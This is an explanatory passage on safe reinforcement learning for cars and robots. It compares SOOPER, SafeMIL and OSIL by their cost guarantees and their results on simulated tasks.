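The guarantee covers the expected total cost, so it doesn't rule out any particular hazardous state. The check also seems to have a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose a crash costs 100 and the budget is 1. A manoeuvre with a 0.9% chance of a crash has an expected cost of 0.9, so it passes. If the car survives, its cost so far is still zero, so the same manoeuvre passes again. Over 100 attempts, the chance of a crash is about 60% and the expected cost is about 60, far above the budget. The guarantee appears to hold only if outcomes have little randomness or the check also counts risks the agent has already taken.

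SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout training on all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had trained under slightly different physics. None of the three comparison methods did so on every task. Wendl and colleagues estimated these costs from batches of 128 episodes, so an acceptable average could hide an occasional bad episode. They also trained a small remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, its average cost stayed within the limit, and it ended with roughly twice the cautious policy's reward.

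A cloned policy would be a weak choice for the cautious policy if the demonstrations cover only ordinary driving. The cautious policy has to take over wherever the bonus has led the car, and a clone may steer wrongly on the verge. An accurate check would predict a high risk there and stop the car from going near the verge, which would keep it safe but allow little exploration.

### Bad examples instead of exploration

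Some organisations already have records of unwanted behaviour, such as accidents or cars running red lights. These records contain information about danger that good demonstrations lack. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses such records to train a policy without any interaction with the environment. The training data in the experiments were 50 recordings marked as bad and 200 unlabelled ones, some good and some bad.

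The labels apply to whole recordings, so the program has to work out which steps were risky. Even a drive that ends at a red light is mostly normal driving. SafeMIL trains a cost model by comparing a group of short clips from bad recordings with a group from unlabelled ones. The bad group should have the higher average cost. Groups work better than single clips because an unlabelled clip may also come from a bad recording. If only 10% of the unlabelled recordings are good, a single clip has a 10% chance of coming from a good one. A group of 16 has an 81% chance of including at least one good clip, and a group of 128 almost always includes one.

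SafeMIL then clones the unlabelled recordings, weighting each by exp(−cost/0.5). A recording with a predicted cost of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one with a predicted cost of 3.

The table shows the average safety cost per episode after training, minus the cost of a reference policy that had access to the true rewards and costs. Lower is better, and a negative number means a policy was safer than the reference. The alternatives are plain cloning and three methods that also try to avoid the bad behaviour.

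| Task | Plain cloning | Best of the four alternatives | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (speed limit) | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer (speed limit) | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant (speed limit) | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circle (boundaries) | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Goal (hazards) | 10.3 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Button (hazards) | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL did best on four of the six tasks but much worse than the best alternative on the circle task. The averages also include some bad runs. On the swimmer task, the worst fifth of runs had an average cost 56 above the reference.

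A later method by the same researchers allows the unlabelled recordings to have any level of risk, instead of being clearly good or bad. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, add the predicted future cost directly to the cloning loss:

loss = −log π(a|s) + w·Q_cost

The first term rewards copying the recorded action, and the second penalises actions that the cost model predicts will end badly. The weight w rises when the policy's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones, and is about 2.7 times its base value when the difference is 1 unit.

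Across six tasks, OSIL's average cost was nearly 2.8 times lower than that of the best alternative. On the circle task, its policy became gradually less safe as the number of bad recordings fell from 50 to 5, because fewer recordings cover fewer kinds of danger.

OSIL and SafeMIL can't cause an accident during training, but they also can't discover anything that isn't in the recordings. A designer could use their cost models to limit later exploration. However, those models learned only from recorded states, and a novelty bonus would soon take the car outside those states.

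### Safety during training and afterwards

Of these methods, only SOOPER has a proof about safety during training. OSIL's theorem bounds how much task reward the policy loses by departing from the recorded behaviour, but doesn't bound danger.

| Method | Safety during training | Safety after training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned barrier function | Violations became rarer but continued | No collisions in the final tests, but no proof |
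| Safe set | No violation counts | No violation counts |
| SafeMimic | 0.6% of actions unsafe, but no proof | No separate count |
| SOOPER | Proved limit on expected cost, under its assumptions | The same limit, if the check stays on |
| OSIL and SafeMIL | No interaction, so no violations | Lower cost on most tasks, but no proof |

Safety after training depends on whether the limit is still active. SOOPER's check and SafeMimic's failure predictors can keep blocking actions once the agent is in use. A policy that learned through a cost has no separate check, so nothing blocks a dangerous action if the car meets a situation unlike those in training.
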